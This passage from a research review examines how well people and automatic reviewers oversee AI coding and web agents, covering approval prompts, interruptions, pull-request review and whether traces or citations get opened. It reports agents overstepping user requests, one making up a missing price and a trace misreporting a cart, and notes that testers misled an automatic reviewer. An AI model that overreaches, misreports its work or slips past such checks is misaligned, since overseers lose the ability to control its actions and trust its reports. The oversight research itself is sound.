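Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after fifty or more prompts. The checker's rejection rate stayed about the same throughout.

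With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6 percent has little sampling error (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 16 percent). The study's design is a bigger concern. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. It is also unclear how much they knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* labels them developers.

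Each tester saw only one planted command, which kept them from learning to look for more. This is enough to estimate how often testers read the prompts on average. But the average would be the same whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or everyone read about one prompt in seven. An employer that wanted better review would need to know which was true, because in the first case it could assign the job to the people who read the prompts.

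A more serious gap is that we don't know the human testers' false-alarm rate, meaning how often they rejected ordinary prompts. Without it, we can't tell how much they recognized danger and how much they were generally inclined to say no. If they rejected 3 percent of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, then the dangerous command made them more than four times as likely to refuse, and some of them evidently saw the danger. If they rejected 13 percent, the danger made almost no difference.

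The fall from 17 to 5 percent may reflect fatigue, but each person contributed only one decision, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached fifty prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start, or their tasks may have had duller prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group or whether they were assigned to it at random.

Anthropic published the experiment in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. The company sells the product, chose the test and reported the results without publishing the commands. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests.

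These points are reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as the rate for working programmers, but they don't make it plausible that working programmers catch most dangerous commands. To do that, they would have to catch them at more than three and a half times the testers' rate, and the settings data are evidence against that.

### Experiments that also counted false alarms

Two experiments by outside researchers measured how often people block an AI agent's overreach, which Anthropic's did not. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6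 percent of this overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

Some of the agent's overreach in Yan's experiment was worse than the rest. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would appreciate it. Participants blocked about two thirds of the other overreaching actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an unremarkable name, but the file contains the raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the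 next step, approved 55.0 percent of the requests that broke the instructions and 91.7 percent of the others.

Other volunteers also saw the original instructions and the history behind the request, organized around its consequences. They approved only 24.2 percent of the bad requests. Compared with volunteers who saw the conventional prompt, they also approved slightly fewer of the good requests and took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. Most of the improvement came from having the extra information. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log approved 32.5 percent of the bad requests, and the difference between the two detailed displays could be due to chance.

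| Experiment | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organized evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

People can tell bad requests from good ones to some extent, at least when the requests are in plain language and the session is short. Yan's participants made all 18 decisions in less than two and a half minutes. But bad requests were far more common in these two experiments than in normal use, and people catch a smaller share of problems when problems are rare. The rates of 45 and 60 percent are therefore probably higher than they would be in everyday work. Anthropic's design, with a single dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones, is more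 realistic in this respect.

The researchers who ran the three experiments also had to decide which requests counted as bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by planting clearly dangerous commands. This makes the testers' low rate of catching them more worrying, but it also means we learn little about the many actions on which sensible people would disagree.

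### Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step

A programmer who approves everything in advance may still be supervising. She can watch the agent work and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, gives some support to this more favourable reading. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20 percent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, more than 40 percent did. But experienced users also interrupted more. Newcomers with around 10 sessions broke into 5 percent of turns, and experienced users into about 9 percent. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

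Anthropic's researchers conclude that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each step in advance and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs redirecting. The technology site The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, wrote of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, because experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners but still let about 91 of 100 turns run without interruption.

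That isn't alarming in itself, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many turns give no reason to interrupt. A good supervisor also interrupts an agent less when it makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The rise has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic's researchers list. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked everyone for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting that setting. Interruptions may also be replacing rejections, because a user can redirect the agent by rejecting a step when prompts are on but has to interrupt it when they are off. In that case, a higher interruption rate wouldn't mean more supervision.

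The averages might combine experienced users who switch off the prompts and stop looking with others who keep the prompts and interrupt often. The post doesn't report how often users interrupted in the auto-approved sessions alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users must have averaged roughly five sessions a day.

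Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work and seldom to stop anything dangerous. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The published list of reasons doesn't include preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

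An interruption also has to come in time. A user can restore a file that the agent has edited, but she can't recall an email it has sent. In a sample of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) by Anthropic's business and developer customers, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't check most of them by hand. The low percentage is a good argument for not asking the user about every action, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions, and only a check beforehand can prevent harm from those.

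### What developers say about their own approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked developers how carefully they review the agent's code and, separately, how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The distinction matters because an action can do harm without leaving a trace in the code. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords and still write a program with no faults.

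Overall, 64 percent of the developers often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. The share for single types ranged from 21 percent, for reading secret or otherwise sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected services. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one, so the survey doesn't show whether the two habits are related.

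Developers who inspected diffs, which are side-by-side comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without a close look.

Respondents who knew about the dangers of agents were not more careful. Of the 147 who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. Nor does it support the idea that warning people is enough.

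The "at least one of seven" threshold is easy to reach, because somebody who examines six types closely and lets web searches through would count. Approving a familiar, harmless command without study can also be sensible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't ask about standing rules that suppress prompts. Screening for bots and careless answers cut 583 submissions to 203, which was probably necessary but may have removed some honest respondents. People also often describe their habits inaccurately.

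The survey is also consistent with the idea that people interrupt agents to steer them. Asked to choose their reasons for stepping in, 65 percent of respondents said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while only 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. That may simply be because risky commands are rarer.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most (76.6 percent) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files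 or to gain extra privileges, which is reasonable if they can recognize a risky request. In Anthropic's experiment, about one tester in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. That experiment involved different people in a different setting, but its result is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of careful reading alone.

### Automatic reviewers in place of prompts

Companies have responded mostly by asking people for approval less often. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code and announced in October 2026 that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. According to the spring post, auto mode allows file reading and edits inside the project folder without further checks. A separate AI model decides whether to allow riskier steps, based on the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It isn't given the agent's explanations, so that they can't influence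 its decision. If it blocks a step, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

The spring version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote then that the change was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic claimed in its August post that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. The two statements are compatible only because the first compares auto mode with a careful user and the second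 with a typical one.

To support the claim with data from real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

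These are percentages of *flagged* sessions, so they can differ even if both modes are equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode, or what share of all sessions they were.

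Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who follow its advice do their most dangerous work in manual mode. A manual session may also include steps that nobody saw because a standing rule approved them automatically. The comparison covers only accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model did the grading. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, which gave the testers and the checker the same commands.

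OpenAI's version, Auto-review, decides whether the agent Codex may act outside its *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can act freely. A second agent makes each decision based on the user's intent, the security rules and the action's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

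In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of the actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. Its 99.1 percent approval rate is harder to interpret because it was measured on requests that users had already approved. If those users approved requests by reflex, some of the rejections counted as unnecessary interruptions may have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not review what happens inside the sandbox.

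Automatic reviewers also struggle when a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* found that reviewers that judge by text block harmless commands along with the dangerous ones they resemble. Its proposed system first runs the command in a copy of the workspace and judges the effects there, which reduced both harm and needless blocking. There is little independent evidence so far on the commercial products. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it let 11 percent of the planted commands through and wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to manipulation.

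Users could also set their own rules in advance. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who decided on every action without rules.

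If an automatic reviewer removes most of the prompts, people might read the remaining ones more carefully. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports whether this happens. Yan's experiment offers a small test, in which 44 participants worked with an automatic reviewer that approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6 percent among people who had to answer all 18 prompts. But ten prompts in two minutes is still a lot, and nobody has yet tested how people respond when the agent asks three times in 10,000 actions.

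## Do developers read the code that AI agents write?

Programmers who approve an agent's commands without reading them may still read the code it writes. Many software projects have a checkpoint for this called a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes awaiting acceptance. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent for a script that deletes customer accounts nobody has used for a year. She or the agent uploads the change to a site such as GitHub, with a title and a description. Her colleagues can compare the old and new lines, see the results of automated tests, comment on particular lines, and ask for changes or approve the request. Someone with permission then merges the change into the project or closes the request without merging it.

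GitHub keeps the code, the comments, the approvals and the time of each event. Researchers who work from these records can count only the reviews that appear in them, so they may miss a review in which a colleague read the code and found nothing wrong.

### Agents' code and people's code in the same projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review. Other AI agents alone reviewed 22.7 percent, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9 percent.

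We need to know how often people review each other's code before we can conclude from these figures that they accept agents' code with little review. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same projects. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from their counts.

| Recorded review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
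| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in about three reviews in ten, whether a person or an agent had written the code. The 61.4 percent comes mostly from projects that this comparison leaves out because the dataset has no human-written pull requests from them. By subtraction, 74 percent of the agent-written pull requests in those projects had no recorded review, and only 10 percent had any human participation. Some of these projects may have a single developer who never had a reviewer for their own code either.

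A missing review also doesn't mean that nobody read the code. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody silently approved it, because they couldn't tell the two apart. They didn't separate merged pull requests from rejected ones either, so some of the "unreviewed" code may never have been merged.

People take part in review differently when an agent wrote the pull request. They were the only reviewers of 5.7 percent of agent-written pull requests, compared with 16.5 percent of human-written ones. On agent-written pull requests, 25.9 percent of their comments steered an agent, for instance by telling it to fix a formatting problem, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones. Steering can be part of a real review, since a developer who tells the agent to correct a faulty date check has probably read that check, but a developer can also tell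 it to rerun the tests without reading any code.

Not counting comments that steered the agent or were addressed to other automated tools, people left about 1.4 comments on each agent-written pull request in which they took part, and about 2.4 on each human-written one. Many of the remaining comments just say "thanks" or "looks good to me". Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents may have received fewer comments because their changes were simpler.

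### Who counts as a reviewer?

Researchers disagree on whether agents' code gets more or less discussion than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than people's. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' code got less discussion, both in total and per changed line.

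Duma and colleagues' counts show how both results could arise. In the projects they compared, agent-written pull requests had more comments overall (about 2.4 each against 1.8) but fewer from people (about 0.66 against 0.79). Agents' code therefore appears to get more attention if AI reviewers' comments are counted, and less if they are left out.

Agents' code gets less independent review than people's if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an author checking her own work, and more if she counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. They found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent.

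The agent wrote the shop's deletion script, so the developer can read it much as she would read a colleague's code. If the script deletes accounts after a month instead of a year, she has a fair chance of noticing. But if she forgot to tell the agent that the shop has to keep accounts with unpaid refunds, the script will do what she asked and look right to her. A colleague who handles refunds might spot the problem at once. It therefore seems best to count her as a check on the agent's mistakes but not on her own. In 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, no second person checked what the developer had asked for.

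In Agarwal and colleagues' data, over half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more projects began to require a review while the reviewers grew used to agents' code.

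The 14 percent figure may depend on definitions, since Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 69 percent of human-written pull requests. The two teams studied different collections of projects, and only one figure is limited to merged code. Approvals without comments probably account for part of the gap.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a stricter definition of review, counting only formal reviews by a person other than the author. It covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use had such a review. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears when the paper weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

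The developers whom the paper calls fleet operators had a review rate below 30 percent, or 40 percent in projects that stayed active throughout. Their rate was only about 50 percent even in early 2024, when the paper's methods detected no AI-written pull requests. Agents therefore can't explain all of the difference between these developers and other developers.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members of the project.

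### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

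Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The study's main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, a factor of about 1.5. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 because there were also more contributors. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
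|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the announcement, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99.

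The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, but silently approved about twice as many pull requests as before. Silent approvals made up about half of the total at both the start and the end, and many of them would count as no human review under Duma and colleagues' rules. Some of these reviewers surely read the code carefully, but since silent approvals doubled while reviews with comments stayed the same, the average pull request likely got less attention.

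The extra volume seems to matter more than who wrote the code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others. After the announcement, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. This fits Duma and colleagues' finding that people take part about equally often in reviews of both kinds of pull request. Reviewers at this company had too much code of every kind and apparently didn't neglect agents' code in particular. By the end, about 90 percent of the code carried the AI label.

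### Do steady revert rates show that the code was sound?

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly. One might expect it to have risen if less human review had let many more faults through. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the study calls essentially flat. It is a weak measure of quality, since reviewers who have stopped reading will also merge most of what they get.

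Reverts are better evidence because some faults get noticed whether or not anyone reviewed the code. If a change breaks an online shop's checkout page, customers will complain within the hour and somebody will probably undo it. A large increase in such failures should have raised the revert rate, but the rate didn't rise. So the study has decent grounds for concluding that quality did not suddenly collapse.

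Reverts are a less reliable measure of subtle faults. Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice the fault, find the pull request that caused it and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. A script that deletes a few accounts it shouldn't could run for months before a customer asks about a refund. We also can't learn much from reverts about security holes, or about code that works but that nobody at the company understands.

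Developers may also have repaired faults instead of reverting them. At the usage level of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The study had no data on whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones from AI. It found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next week or two. But that test only links changes within the same project, so it doesn't show whether a fix was for the code that the AI had just written.

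Much of the code was also only a few months old when the data ended, so its faults had little time to surface. If the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, they partly explain the steady revert rate. The evidence makes widespread obvious failures unlikely, but it doesn't show how many hidden faults got through.

### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom also worked at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The group was small and mostly made up of experienced, heavy users, so we can't infer how common any habit is. But the interviews give some idea of what developers do before they approve an agent's work.

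One problem is that the code is unfamiliar. A developer who asks an agent for a function has to learn how it works by reading it, rather than by writing it. One participant spent quite a while working out the code to make a small change, such as to a font size. Another delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but a beginner in Go would probably miss many mistakes that an expert would see.

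Participants often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are much quicker to read than code. This is only as reliable as the tests, which participants sometimes had the agent write too. An agent that wrongly interprets "a year" as the calendar year may well write a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass. One participant argued that people should take full responsibility for checking the tests and could then ignore the code altogether. This position is coherent, but it requires tests that cover everything the software is supposed to do, including requirements that nobody mentioned, such as a refund rule.

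When participants asked an agent to correct one thing, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. Reviewing a 400-line change once, and then again after each of four rounds of fixes, means reading 2,000 lines. This gives reviewers a reason to let small flaws pass or to skim from the second round on.

Some participants checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others glanced at summaries or function names. One participant gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake. Participants were also less careful with prototypes, which is sensible if the prototype never becomes the product. By contrast, one developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

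### What reviewers say they demand

In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code. Reviewers of pull requests describe themselves as even stricter. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the same team, covers how reviewers decide what to look at first. It evidently draws on the same survey, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

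| Share of respondents | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't verify a part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Likely to accept a tidy-up of working code if the tests pass | 52.3% | 19.7% |

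Respondents reported different checks for AI-written code than for human-written code, but not more of them. More respondents said they would run or inspect the tests, and about a fifth said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with a ninth for human-written code. The most common reason they gave for finding AI-written code harder to approve was that it missed the project's context, such as unwritten rules or earlier decisions.

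Many reviewers also set conditions before they start. About two thirds wanted AI-written code to pass its tests first, 56.9 percent wanted a clear description, and 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. A vague, AI-generated description led 64.9 percent to postpone or skip the review, and a very large change without a clear breakdown deterred about half. Only 19.2 percent said they applied the same conditions to everyone. If reviewers behave as they say, some of the pull requests without a recorded review are ones they refused to spend time on, not ones they carelessly approved.

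This is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which developers often accepted code once it passed the tests. The interviewees were mostly checking code from their own agents, while the survey covered pull requests in general, and people may well be stricter with a stranger's AI-written code than with their own. Survey respondents also answered about human-written code and then about AI-written code, which encourages them to contrast the two. Partly for this reason, Rahman and colleagues describe the differences in willingness to accept as upper bounds.

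Evidence from the company that doubled its output only modestly supports the claims that reviewers are stricter with AI-written code. AI-labelled pull requests there took longer to review, but they merged as often as the others and went through no more rounds of review. If reviewers blocked AI-written code more than twice as often when in doubt, those pull requests would probably have merged less often. However, the company's reviewers were not the people who made the claims, and the company wanted more merged pull requests.

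Rahman and colleagues cite a few experiments on whether reviewers are tougher on AI-written code, and the results are mixed. In a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, telling participants that code came from an AI led them to do more of some kinds of checking and to perform better on some measures. Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept changes labelled as written by a person or by an AI, and found no clear effect of the label. However, developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. That is worrying for companies whose agents write bigger changes than their staff do. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-labelled pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others.

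## Do logs, traces and source links lead people to inspect AI work?

A pull request shows reviewers the changed code, but source links, logs and traces often take another click to open, so people have to decide to look at them. How often people open these records is a separate question from whether doing so helps them find errors. The records could also do harm if people trust an answer more because it comes with links or a log that they never open.

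### How often people click on the sources

The best data on whether people open source links come from web searches. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many search results, with links to some of the pages behind it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 US adults who let the Center record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, 18 percent of which produced a summary. People clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of their visits to pages with a summary.

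*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure, but it is by Pew researchers and uses the same month of browsing data, so it isn't a newer measurement.

The true rate of clicks on cited sources is probably somewhat higher. Pew counted clicks on only the first three cited links, and it collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when Google may have cited different pages. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user asks for more. People also clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, and some of them may have wanted to check the summary. Even if all of them did, people opened a cited source or an ordinary result in only about one visit in eleven.

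People who don't click aren't necessarily careless. The median summary was 67 words long, and someone who wants to know a film's running time has little reason to read further. Even on pages without a summary, people clicked a result in only 15 percent of visits. Searches that produce summaries also differ from other searches, for instance by being longer, which could explain part of the drop from 15 to 8 percent. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the search and for differences between people, but they make no causal claim.

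A reader has to check the cited page to know whether it supports an AI summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of them, though some of those claims may still be true. The quality of a source was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim, so a reader who only notices that a link leads to a respected site learns little about whether it backs up the summary.

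People who need the sources for their own work may open them more. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. The logs cover 258,935 queries from February to August 2025, by users who agreed to share them. Clicking on a citation in one of Asta's reports opens a card with the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Users engaged more deeply with these citations as they gained experience. But a researcher may well open a paper because she plans to cite it, not because she doubts the AI's account of it. Haddad and colleagues use clicks through to papers as a sign of satisfaction, because those clicks predict whether the user comes back.

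For an agent's log, the equivalent of Pew's figure would be the share of finished tasks whose log somebody opened. The large datasets on coding agents count approvals, interruptions and review comments, which aren't enough to calculate that share. The same problem arises with *content credentials*, which are signed provenance records attached to images. A viewer can open one to see, for example, whether an AI tool made or edited the image. The number of cameras and programs that attach credentials shows how widely they are available, but not how many viewers open them.

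In a small laboratory study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people an agent's answers, summaries of how it had reached them and, on the same screen, the full trace. The participants' only job was to decide whether the answers were right. Half of them used the text of the trace, and together the participants went back to the original trace 14 times in about 105 tasks. People at work, with other things to do, would presumably consult it less.

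### Trust in links that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw either no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links were taken at random from other participants' questions, so they were probably irrelevant to the answer.

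Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over that number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent, and 42 percent of participants did it at least once. This is a generous definition of checking, since glancing at an address takes much less effort than reading the page.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, but they did trust relevant citations more than random ones, presumably because some participants looked at them. Participants were randomly assigned to see citations or not, so this is good evidence that the mere presence of citations raises trust.

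Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people monitor what they distrust, but the correlation could also arise if looking at the links made people more doubtful. Trust was also self-reported, and the participants had no stake in the answers.

### What people found when they did look

In three studies published in February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington asked people to check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of using agents. Magentic-UI's ordinary trace lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots.

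In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The researchers then checked the results, excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family saves with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one failure with the pizza order shows that a trace can be wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

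In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

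These figures measure what the person and the agent achieved together. They include errors that people spotted but couldn't fix or decided to accept, so they aren't rates of missed errors. One participant knew a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was "probably good enough". The study also had no group without a trace, so it can't show whether the trace helped.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and having to judge the agent's answer.

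- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made.

The counts below follow from the published percentages.

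| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Participants missed most of the wrong answers with the flowchart. They did best with the specification but took over two minutes longer. Each display had its own three tasks, however, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to catch. The best and worst displays also differed by only six judgements.

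Participants' opinions of the displays didn't closely match how they used them. On average, they ranked the full trace first for helping them check an answer, because of its detail, but it came last in overall preference.

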